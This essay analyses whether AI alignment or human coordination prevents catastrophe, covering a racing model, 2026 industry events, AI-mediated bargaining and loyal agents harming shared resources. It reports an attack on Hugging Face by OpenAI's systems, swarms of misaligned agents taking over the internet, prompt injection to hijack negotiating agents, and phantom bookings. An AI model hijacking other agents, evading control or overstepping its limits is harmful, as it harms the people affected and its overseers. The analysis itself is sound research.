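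The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI capable of such tasks will exceed the limit if its makers take no care to align it.
2. Some laboratories are trying to build AI as powerful as they can without such care, and nobody is stopping them.
3. One laboratory's success in aligning its AI doesn't prevent another from building a deadly one, unless somebody uses the aligned AI to stop the others.
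4. If humanity refuses to build such systems until it has proof that they are safe enough, no deadly one gets built.
5. Therefore human alignment is both necessary and sufficient, and AI alignment is useful at most as a way of achieving it.

The first premise may be false, since some researchers already expect current methods to be enough to align AI. If alignment turned out to be easy, every developer might use it because customers prefer systems that do what they ask, and nobody would need to negotiate an agreement. Someone could answer that humanity would still be "aligned" because no one would be building deadly AI, but then the claim that human alignment is necessary becomes true by definition.

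The essay's treatment of the third premise has the same problem. Yudkowsky's example of using an aligned superintelligence to stop others is having it "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train AI. The essay calls this achieving human alignment by force. If force counts, technical alignment could come first and make restraint possible afterwards, so the argument doesn't show that human agreement must come before technical success. The premise also leaves out defence. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If defenders keep the advantage, a deadly system might exist without killing a billion people.

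The fourth premise is the most secure, but it would permit an AI with a 49% chance of killing a billion people on each task. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of two such tasks ends in disaster is 1 − 0.51², or about 74%. The restraint must also last, because a single laboratory that abandons it after fifty years could undo it.

Even if the whole argument worked, its goal is to prevent mass death, not to make people better. A world government that banned advanced AI through surveillance and prison camps would meet that goal. The essay's writer, who was born in the Soviet Union, warns that achieving global agreement fast enough "could easily end up worse" than extinction. In MacAskill's terms, the argument is about surviving, and some ways of following it would greatly reduce flourishing.

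### Why developers race

The second premise raises the question of why developers who know the danger would take too little care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI is safe. If the winning team chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

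A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and the AI is safe. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/(*n* × *e*), or 1 if that is smaller. If they know everyone's capability, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. A few cases show how much this matters:

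| Teams | Enmity | What teams know about capabilities | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | nothing | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | nothing | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | everything | 67% |

Extra rivals increase the danger here because each team's chance of winning is smaller, so it gives up less by taking risks. Enmity increases it because losing to a careful rival becomes almost as bad as a disaster. More surprisingly, knowing the teams' positions can also increase it. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.6. A second team that knows this can win by choosing just under 0.5. If enmity is 1, it prefers nearly a 50% chance of a safe victory to certain defeat, so the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.1 to remove the temptation. In a close race where everyone knows the positions, almost no team takes precautions.

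This is a cooperation problem like the prisoner's dilemma. With two ignorant teams and maximum enmity, each team has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance that its AI is safe, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both promised full safety and kept the promise, each would expect 0.5. In the model, the teams can't make such promises, and the first to finish takes everything. They also gain nothing from a reputation for safety, which Amodei thinks matters a great deal. He describes a "race to the top" and says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is plausible, although the evidence is his own account of his company's success. Mowshowitz objects that a company competing from the front also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

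The model also shows why solving alignment in theory wouldn't make the first AI safe. If the solution slows a team down, competition affects whether the team uses it. A solution that doesn't slow teams down would remove the temptation to skimp on safety, so people would need less cooperation to survive.

### What developers and governments did in 2026

Events in 2026 gave some evidence of how much developers will give up. In February, Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. The leader in the racing model behaves very similarly.

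Opinion among developers shifted over the summer. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* discusses a letter that asked people to prepare for a possible slowdown, and says the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems left many people far more alarmed. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for actually slowing down, because AI was starting to help build its own successors, which could make progress outrun people's ability to control it, and because a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack but more capable could do catastrophic damage. Amodei thought such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6–12 months.

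Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult and would require government support. An agreement among rivals to hold back new products can resemble the cement producers' cartel, even when its purpose is to protect everyone else.

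Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to acting on the endorsement. Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his evaluators, but the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it is voluntary.

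Anthropic did accept some restraint after October. It delayed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* also reports that the company moved more than 100 people from work on capabilities to alignment and safety. It began an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model to research the capabilities of the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days to stop models from building their successors without human involvement. The two rules are not identical, but the difference in length fits the model's prediction that a company will accept much less restraint alone than it would want everyone to accept together.

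Anthropic also released two leading models in November and went public. *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), a report from the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing their most advanced models and said they meant to moderate the work, not stop it. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

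Mowshowitz welcomes the promise to admit evaluators but says that companies have only partly kept it, because full access would expose valuable intellectual property. Evaluators can make agreements easier to trust by confirming that a company is following its safety rules. But in the racing model, if rivals also learn from them how close the race is, everyone may take less care. Ideally, evaluators would report in detail on a company's precautions while revealing little about its capabilities.

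Coordination between countries has moved more slowly. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments had agreed to start talks by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times (2026), in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, also reported him as saying that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences.

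Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At a summit there, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A day later, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These steps could prevent an accident from becoming a war, but they don't limit what either country may build.

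Amodei would combine talks with continued controls on chip exports to China. The racing model supports this policy, because a larger lead allows the leader to be more careful. But if the controls also increase enmity, that may cancel part of the benefit.

A report that Fudan University summarises proposes that leading laboratories in several countries suspend work together, on the same conditions and with effective verification, because a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. This conclusion fits most of this record.

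### Pausing for the problems that alignment leaves open

Most of these proposals would use a slowdown to work on alignment and security. Some advocates of a pause also want time for the problems that Cotra says alignment leaves open, and for others such as mass unemployment and the treatment of animals and digital minds. Failure on any one of these might be disastrous. Suppose there are six such problems, and people have an independent 80% chance of solving each in time. They would then have a 0.8⁶, or about 26%, chance of solving all six. A pause that raised each chance to 90% would roughly double this to 53%. Work on a single problem, even if it guaranteed a solution, would raise it only to about 33%.

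Advocates of a pause don't want to leave these problems to an aligned superintelligence, because its makers would face a dilemma. If they fix its values permanently, they have to get the moral questions right beforehand. If they leave it open to correction so that people can keep working on those questions, whoever controls it first might use it to take power, and making it available to everyone would help people who want to do harm. This is a good argument against counting on the AI to solve these problems, though there may be workable arrangements between these extremes. The calculation also exaggerates the danger if people can recover from some failures. Mass unemployment, for instance, would be terrible, but a later government could still tax the owners of AI and pay everyone else.

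A pause in AI development helps only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Studying them would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria." Today's models are a rich source of evidence, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to moral problems. People could have spent the past century working out what they owe to animals, and they didn't need more powerful AI to do it, so a pause would help only if they wanted to use the extra time.

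### How alignment and cooperation could help each other

People can work on alignment and cooperation at the same time. A small change to the racing model shows how the two might combine. Suppose researchers find methods that halve the time each precaution takes. A leader who is 0.1 ahead, with enmity at 1, can then choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.1. Halving enmity instead would also allow 0.2, and doing both would allow 0.4. The risk of disaster falls from 90% to 80% with either change alone, and to 60% with both.

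Outside the model, alignment and cooperation could each make the other easier to achieve. A slower race would give researchers time to test alignment methods, and cheaper methods would make it easier for a company to keep a promise to use them. AI systems that people can trust might also help rivals check and negotiate agreements. The Hugging Face attack suggests that even a failure can start this process, since it helped persuade Amodei to call for coordination. But companies could also respond by blaming one another and keeping their next incident secret.

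Solving alignment might end some of the cooperation that helped to solve it. Amodei's case for slowing down rests largely on the danger of losing control. If researchers remove that danger, companies will have much less reason to hold back, even though animals and digital minds may need a longer slowdown than the companies did. Restraint would then continue only if enough people already wanted it for the sake of animals and digital minds, or if earlier agreements had created institutions that could enforce it for reasons other than the developers' own safety.

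## Could AI that serves people faithfully make agreement easier?

AI systems that people trust might bring about some of the cooperation that alignment alone does not. Rival companies, hostile governments and neighbours who disagree about a new building often fail to agree even when a deal would leave all of them better off. Bargaining may take too much time or money, or each side may hide what it knows and doubt that the other will keep its word. Sometimes there is no deal that both sides would want. A faithful AI agent, meaning an intent-aligned system that acts for one person or organisation, removes some of these obstacles but does little about others.

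### The cost of bargaining

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) considers what happens when one person's activity harms another and the two can negotiate. Suppose a workshop would earn £500 by running a noisy machine every night for a week, and the noise would cost a neighbour £800 in lost sleep and work. If the workshop has a right to make noise, the neighbour can pay it £650 to stop, and both gain. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the workshop can't offer enough to change her mind. The machine stays off in both cases, but the right affects whether the neighbour has to pay.

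Suppose a lawyer charges £400 to arrange the deal. Stopping the machine would make the two of them only £300 better off in total, so if the workshop has the legal right to run it, they don't make the deal and the noise continues. Coase knew that costs like this are rarely small, which is why people so often rely on regulation or put up with the harm.

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make such deals nearly free. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma broadcasts a high price for diesel lorries to enter their street. A delivery lorry's agent compares this price with the cost of a detour and either pays or reroutes the lorry. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the way.

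The saving should matter most where many people each lose a little. If a factory's smoke costs 10,000 residents £8 each, nobody will hire a lawyer over £8, even though the total harm is £80,000. Krier imagines the residents' agents immediately forming a coalition and naming a joint price. In a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Obadia (2026) similarly hopes agents will act as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify agreements cheaply.

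This is the most convincing part of the case for AI agents, because it requires only that the agents be competent and loyal. But *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of such agents, notes that their effects will depend partly on whether they work within one platform or across several. A shopping site's own agent may not search very hard for a better price elsewhere. Some of the effort that AI saves people is also useful. A reader of Krier's essay points out that AI lets job applicants send out customised CVs in bulk, so a carefully written application no longer shows an employer that the applicant really wants the job.

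### What each side hides

Easier bargaining doesn't help much if the parties mislead each other. Research on war helps explain why. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments ever fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them.

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Country A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cause each side losses worth 15. A expects 60 − 15 = 45 from war, and B expects 40 − 15 = 25. Any division that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both than fighting.

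But suppose A may have a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%. With the weapon, A expects 75 from war and won't accept less. Without it, A would still like to get 75, so it has a reason to claim it has the weapon. B can't tell whether the claim is true. If B offers 50, it gets a good deal if A is bluffing and a war if A is telling the truth. Fearon argues that talking may not solve this problem, because both sides gain from exaggerating their strength or their willingness to fight.

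An agent that faithfully serves its principal will bluff when bluffing benefits the principal, unless the principal or the agent's developer forbids it. Two such agents could exchange messages much faster than people can without either learning anything it could trust.

### A buyer and a seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, calculated how much value can be lost because of secrets like these. Suppose one person owns a violin and another might buy it. Each knows what the violin is worth to them. They know only that the other person's value is equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £1,000 and doesn't depend on their own.

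Ideally they would trade whenever the buyer's value is higher. Let *d* be the difference between the buyer's value and the seller's. For positive differences its probability density is 1 − *d*, so the average gain from ideal trade, counting pairs who don't trade as zero, is

∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or about £167.

One way to make both people honest is to charge the buyer whatever value the seller reports, and pay the seller whatever value the buyer reports. Neither can then improve their own price by lying. But if the violin is worth £400 to the seller and £600 to the buyer, the buyer pays £400 and the seller receives £600, so someone else has to supply the missing £200. On average the missing amount is 1/6, which equals the entire average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would work. Without outside money, no set of rules can guarantee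 every worthwhile trade while leaving both people willing to take part.

The result covers every possible way of bargaining. Whatever the rules are and whatever strategies people use, a mediator could get the same outcome by asking both people for their values in confidence and then making the moves they would have made. It is therefore enough to study arrangements in which both people do best by answering honestly. Having highly capable AI agents bargain for them doesn't avoid the problem either, as long as no one can check the agents' claims about their principals.

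The best the pair can do is to trade only when the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4. The average gain is then

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* from 1/4 to 1 = 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64,

which is about 84% of the ideal. They lose 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the trades with the least to gain.

A simple game achieves this. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. The seller's best strategy is to ask for two thirds of their value plus £250, and the buyer's is to offer two thirds of their value plus £83. If the item is worth £400 to the seller and £600 to the buyer, the seller asks for £517 and the buyer offers £483, so they don't trade, even though trading would have gained them £200 in total. Each shaded their price in the hope of a better deal, which was sensible given what they knew.

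Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, compare this with simply fixing the price at £500 and letting each person take it or leave it:

| Arrangement | When they trade | Average gain | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal trade | buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary, self-financing rules | buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
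| Fixed price of 1/2 | seller's value is below 1/2 and buyer's is above | 1/8 | 75% |

A fixed price does surprisingly well and gives nobody a reason to lie or to guess what the other person is thinking. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also proves that, despite private information, the best rules for trades of this kind capture at least half of the ideal gains, however the two values are distributed. In some cases the impossibility disappears. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

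### If agents could prove what their principals want

The theorem assumes that nobody can check what either side reports. AI agents might make checking possible. Suppose both people have used their agents for years, and the agents have detailed records of what their users want. A mediator that both sides trust could inspect the records, work out both values, set a price halfway between them and then delete what it had seen. The owner of the £400 violin would sell it for £500. On average, the buyer and seller would capture the full gain of 1/6.

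Not everyone would welcome this. A buyer who values the violin at the full £1,000 can expect to gain £250 with the mediator but £281 in the game where both sides name a price, because the game lets the buyer hide how keen they are. A buyer who values it at £500 can expect to gain about £63 with the mediator and only £31 in the game. Keen buyers therefore have a reason to refuse inspection. But if everyone knows that inspection is available, the seller can take a refusal as a sign that the buyer is keen and ask for more. This makes refusing less attractive, and eventually nearly everyone may agree to disclose.

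People could still mislead their own agents. Someone who expects their agent to be inspected might falsely tell it that a violin is worth £500 to them, or use one agent for private matters and another for bargaining. Disclosure could also favour the stronger party. An employer might demand that applicants prove the lowest wage they would accept, and then offer exactly that. More deals would succeed, but workers could end up worse off than when they could keep that figure private.

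In military disputes, proving a claim may itself be dangerous. If country A shows country B its secret weapon, B may learn how to defeat it. An AI inspector that reported only whether the weapon works would be very useful if both governments believed it was honest and would leak nothing.

Some arrangements may not require people to disclose their private information. For harms such as pollution, *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) proposes payments that depend on how far each participant's action differs from the market average and on results that everyone can observe. It argues that these payments lead to efficient outcomes while private information stays private. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof about a single buyer and seller, because the setting here involves many participants and a shared result.

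### Why loyal agents still defect

Even if two loyal agents could each read everything the other knows, they would still both defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting gets an agent's principal more whatever the other agent does. In the version used earlier, their principals get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both agents had cooperated.

The agents can avoid mutual defection if they can commit to cooperating. Suppose each first deposits 3 with a third party, who keeps the deposit of anyone who defects. As with a court's fine, a loss of more than 2 makes defecting the worse choice, so both cooperate and get their deposits back. A loyal agent would agree to this arrangement, since its principal gets 3 instead of 1.

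The deposit works only if somebody can tell who defected. If the third party catches a defector with probability *q*, a deposit of *D* must satisfy *q* × *D* > 2. The deposit must therefore exceed 2 if the third party catches every defection, and 8 if it catches only a quarter of them. Better verification reduces the deposit needed, but it can't replace commitment, because without a deposit or some other penalty, a defector loses nothing by being caught.

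An AI agent's loyalty to its principal can make commitment harder. When the agent makes a promise, the other side needs to know whether it would break that promise if its principal later ordered it to, and an intent-aligned agent probably would. The promise is reliable only if the principal has given up the power to reverse it, for example by handing over a deposit or by using an agent that would refuse the order. But people who worry about losing control of AI want to be able to correct and redirect it at any time. That control makes the system safer for its owner but gives everyone else less reason to trust its promises.

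Reputation may make agreement easier when AI agents negotiate for people. An individual makes few important deals, so strangers have little evidence of whether that person keeps promises. An AI agent that acts for millions of people could build a long record. Its developer would lose customers if the agent became known for cheating, and so has a reason to stop users from ordering it to lie or break agreements. That incentive is weaker when a deal is so valuable that breaking it is worth the loss of reputation. Until such agents are widely used, a person whose agent always tells the truth may also do badly against someone who negotiates in person and exaggerates.

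Krier accepts that agents need a state to enforce their agreements. If a delivery company refuses to pay the fee its agent agreed to, a court has to make it pay. But nobody can enforce a contract against the state itself, so people who hold political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later. Krier hopes that public records of prices and automated audits would deter abuse. They probably would where courts and voters can still punish the abuse that audits find.

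Fearon identifies the same difficulty between countries. Suppose everyone knows that A's chance of winning a war will rise from 60% to 90% in ten years. A would gladly promise B a permanent share of 30, which is more than the 25 B expects from fighting now. But once A is stronger, B will expect −5 from a war, so A could demand the whole territory. If B cares mostly about the long run, it may fight now, even though the two countries agree on every fact and both would prefer the deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that such commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

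A deal made early enough might prevent this. Rivals can insure each other only while neither knows who will win, as finm (2026), a researcher at the AI research nonprofit Forethought writing under a forum name, points out in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of ending up with everything, and each values a share of the world's resources at the square root of its size. The gamble is then worth 0.5 to each, while a guaranteed half is worth about 0.71. Both would therefore prefer to agree in advance to split the resources, but once one has won, it has no reason to share.

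The winner still has to keep its promise once it is strong enough to ignore everyone else. finm suggests using AI systems to monitor and enforce the treaty, and having ways to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived. One reader proposes that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together, which would remove the need to enforce a treaty between two. Another replies that if the countries could cooperate that well, they should first agree not to build one until they know how to do it safely. The second reader seems right, because a joint project requires at least as much trust as a pause, and a mistake in it would be much harder to undo.

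### When people want incompatible things

Sometimes no deal would benefit both sides. If a developer would pay at most £50,000 to build something that its neighbours would pay £80,000 to avoid, the right result is no deal. The problem is harder when people care about beating each other. If two rivals each want only to be ahead, faithful agents will pursue that aim as readily as any other, but they will have nothing to trade because any gain for one is a loss for the other.

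Other aims, such as control of a holy site, only seem impossible to divide. Fearon thinks indivisibility could cause war in principle but finds it less convincing as an explanation, since countries can usually offer payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. Two countries might both prefer tossing a coin for the holy site to fighting over it, but the loser might fight anyway.

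Agents also don't settle who starts with which rights. If the lorry company has a right to use the street, a poor family may be unable to pay it to stay away, even though the same family would refuse a large sum to give up their child's clean air if they held the right. Krier acknowledges this and says democratic politics should settle the starting rights. He would also use equal votes instead of prices for some community decisions, and give poorer people vouchers for good agents. These proposals are sensible, but they require people to agree on a fair distribution before the bargaining starts.

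Krier's treatment of holdouts has a similar gap. Suppose a developer needs the consent of ten homeowners, each of whom would accept £2,000. In his scheme, the owners privately enter their lowest acceptable prices, and software turns these into one offer with the same payment for everyone. He says that inflating the number doesn't increase anyone's payment, but this is true only if the inflated number doesn't affect the common price. If everyone has to consent, the highest number sets that price. An owner who enters £4,000 doubles everyone's payment, as long as the developer can afford the £40,000 total. His other remedies include taxing people on the value they claim and making those who veto a project compensate those who lose from the veto. Both could work, but they rely on an authority that can tax people who never agreed to the scheme.

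### What experiments have found

Experiments have tested parts of this idea. The best known used the "Habermas Machine", a system that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People in small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it. The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views often moved closer together.

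This is good evidence that AI can make common ground easier to find. But the preference for the AI was modest, and agreement at the end of a session may not last. The participants also had little reason to bluff, because nobody had to pay for what the group agreed on or carry it out, so the experiment provides little evidence about private information or commitment.

In a later study, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then conducted more than 100,000 negotiations with each other. Friendly agents tended to do well, much as friendly human negotiators do, and domineering ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some contestants used prompt injection, sending text designed to take control of the other side's agent. Loyalty is therefore of little use in a negotiation unless the agent is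 also secure, because a message from the other side could trick even a loyal agent into acting against its principal's interests.

Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which some AI agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when searching was easy, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. The agents also tended to accept the first offer, which gave businesses 10 to 30 times more advantage from responding quickly than from having a better product. If real agents behaved like this, businesses would compete on speed and customers would lose much of the benefit of easier bargaining.

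Imas and Krishnan found a similar decline as the number of agents grew in a simpler setting. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. Barter worked with very few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half the attempts succeeded. A central planner improved the results only slightly, and letting the agents issue IOUs didn't help much either. The IOUs never became money, although the agents' conversations showed that they understood why money would be useful. When the researchers added an exchange with bids, offers and a common currency, every agent got what it wanted.

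These agents had no human principals, and the exchange worked without friction, so the perfect score is probably too optimistic. Models have also improved quickly since, and newer ones might barter better. But disloyalty and conflicting interests didn't cause the failures. Everyone could have gained, and the agents still needed an institution that somebody else had designed. This supports Krier's view that agents will need further institutions on top of them, and it counts against the hope that good rules will emerge once enough agents talk to each other.

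Trials with real people are harder to run. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* announced one for June 2026 at a temporary village in California, where organisers expected more than 500 visitors over four weeks, with about 150 there at a time. Visitors staying for several days would each get an agent that could arrange meetings, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. The trial was meant to show how trust between agents develops and whether people find the agents useful. People who choose to spend a week together probably agree about more than a factory and its neighbours do, so success there would be only limited evidence that agents can help with harder disputes.

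### Tools for coordination, and for collusion

In April 2026, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* described six tools that developers could start building with existing systems. They address different obstacles:

| Tool | How it would work | What it would make easier |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | An AI interviews up to 300 people separately, drafts a proposal and revises it after complaints | Finding terms |
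| Automated negotiation | Each side's agent talks to a neutral mediator, which searches for deals that both would like | Finding terms, and sharing some secrets |
| Cheap arbitration | An AI adjudicator gathers evidence, explains its ruling and releases deposits | Keeping promises |
| Background networking | Agents look for people whose wants and offers match | Finding partners |
| Structured transparency | An AI compares an institution's public claims with its internal records | Detecting lies |
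| Confidential monitoring | An AI auditor examines one side's data, answers agreed questions and deletes the data | Sharing secrets and keeping promises |

Forethought's earlier *AI tools for existential security* suggested that automated negotiation could help AI laboratories and nations find deals and commit to them. Judging by the later designs, committing to a deal seems likely to be harder than finding one. Facilitation already works in simple forms, but confidential monitoring needs an auditor that both sides trust and neither can deceive. AI makes convincing false records easy to produce, so an auditor that reads only the files it receives might certify false ones. It may have to make its own enquiries, perhaps even by sending robots to inspect a site.

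An adjudicator also has to be consistent, because few people would accept a ruling that depends on which side's argument the judge read first. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) cites work by Tennant and colleagues in which four leading models changed their moral judgments in up to 22% of cases when given the same considerations in a different order.

The main objection to these tools is that they would also help people cooperate to do harm. Forethought mentions criminal gangs, coup plotters, firms that fix prices, and AI companies that collude against the rest of society. Confidential tools are especially risky because they let conspirators trust each other while hiding their activities from outsiders. A government that demanded access to every private agreement could prevent this, but it would gain a frightening power over everyone else. Forethought also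 worries that people may become more selfish if automated contracts replace the social habits that now reward decency.

Forethought replies that the benefits are very large, that somebody will probably build these tools anyway, and that careful developers can choose the safer kinds. By making it easier to organise, facilitation tools could also help the public more than they help cartels, because small groups with a clear common interest already organise fairly easily, while large groups such as consumers or citizens find it very hard. Confidential monitoring might help cartels more, since conspirators' main problem is often that they can't trust each other. It therefore seems much better to start with tools that work in public.

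### Bargaining under competitive pressure

Some researchers who study conflict between AI systems claim that intent alignment doesn't ensure sound bargaining when AIs compete intensely. The ability to make binding promises, which lets players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate, also lets an agent make binding threats.

Suppose two loyal systems divide resources worth 100. Each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stay flexible or commit irrevocably to taking 60. If both stay flexible, they get 50 each. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other gives way and gets 40. If both commit, their demands conflict, and they fight and end up with 20 each. Each system therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what it expects the other to choose.

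When the agents are alike and neither can predict the other, the only stable pattern is for each to commit a third of the time. Committing then yields 20 × 1/3 + 60 × 2/3, or about 46.7, the same as staying flexible, which yields 40 × 1/3 + 50 × 2/3. In one case out of nine, both commit and the fight occurs, even though each system served its principal as well as it could.

Highly capable systems might see this danger and avoid it, for instance by agreeing on a neutral mediator before either makes a commitment. But whoever commits first has an advantage, so each side has a reason to act before a mediator is in place. Developers may also train their systems on the judgments of people who have never faced such a problem, and in a race they have little time to find out whether those judgments were any good. A principal could prevent a fight in this example by telling its system never to make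 irrevocable threats. But the system would then have to accept 40 whenever the other side committed, and a principal afraid of falling behind may not be willing to give that instruction.

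## How could well-behaved AI make cooperation worse?

Even when loyal systems don't fight each other, they can damage something many people share, make it easier for people to treat each other badly, or leave powerful people with less need for others' help. In each case the AI may be doing exactly what its principal wants, so better alignment would not necessarily prevent the harm.

### Faithful agents and empty restaurants

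*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI systems reserve restaurant tables, and each has learnt to make phantom bookings to guarantee its own users a seat. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems treat the phantom bookings as real demand. Although every system does its job perfectly, fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, prices surge, and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

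Suppose a town has 100 restaurant tables and 100 people who each want one. If every agent books a single table, everyone eats. But an agent can book two at no extra charge so that its user can choose between them on the night. If the first 50 agents do this, they take all 100 tables, so 50 people get no dinner while 50 tables stand empty. The next week, the other agents will book earlier and book two tables as well, because otherwise their users may get nothing. If one agent then goes back to booking a single table, it hurts its own user without solving the problem.

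Intent alignment wouldn't stop an agent from booking tables it didn't expect to use unless its user objected to the practice. A developer could train the agent to refuse anyway, but it would then serve its users worse than rival agents did, and some users would switch.

Trivedi and colleagues trace the problem to the way developers build AI. Developers usually train a system as if the world were a fixed source of feedback. In the standard mathematical model, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ if the system takes action *a* in state *s*, and this probability doesn't depend on how the system generally behaves. After release, other people and machines observe the system's policy *π*, which is its general way of behaving, and adjust to it. The probabilities then become *P<sub>π</sub>*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which differ from those in training. For example, a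 restaurant starts overbooking once it notices phantom bookings. The harder a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change it.

People may adapt slowly and without noticing. In another of their examples, junior radiologists learn from images that an AI has already marked, while senior ones lose the skill of reading scans unaided. Both groups then confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations. Eventually, few people can catch its mistakes.

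Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a more capable AI could predict these responses and plan for them, because a widely used AI creates new situations, people change their behaviour when they know that something is predicting it, and there are too many participants to model. This seems too pessimistic about ordinary cases. Hotels already allow for guests who cancel, and a system could predict overbooking without predicting everything else. Their point about legitimacy is harder to answer. People may resist an arrangement that nobody consulted them about, even if an AI has correctly predicted that it would work.

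Großmann gives further examples of actions that are harmless individually but harmful together. If police send more officers to one area, they record more crime there, and a system that learns from these records may send even more. Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that this loop can keep escalating even when officers record crime accurately wherever they go. Many institutions also rely on complaints and applications taking effort to write. If every resident's agent files a polite, well-argued objection to every planning application, officials can't read them all, and people with serious objections lose their chance to be heard.

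### High prices without an agreement

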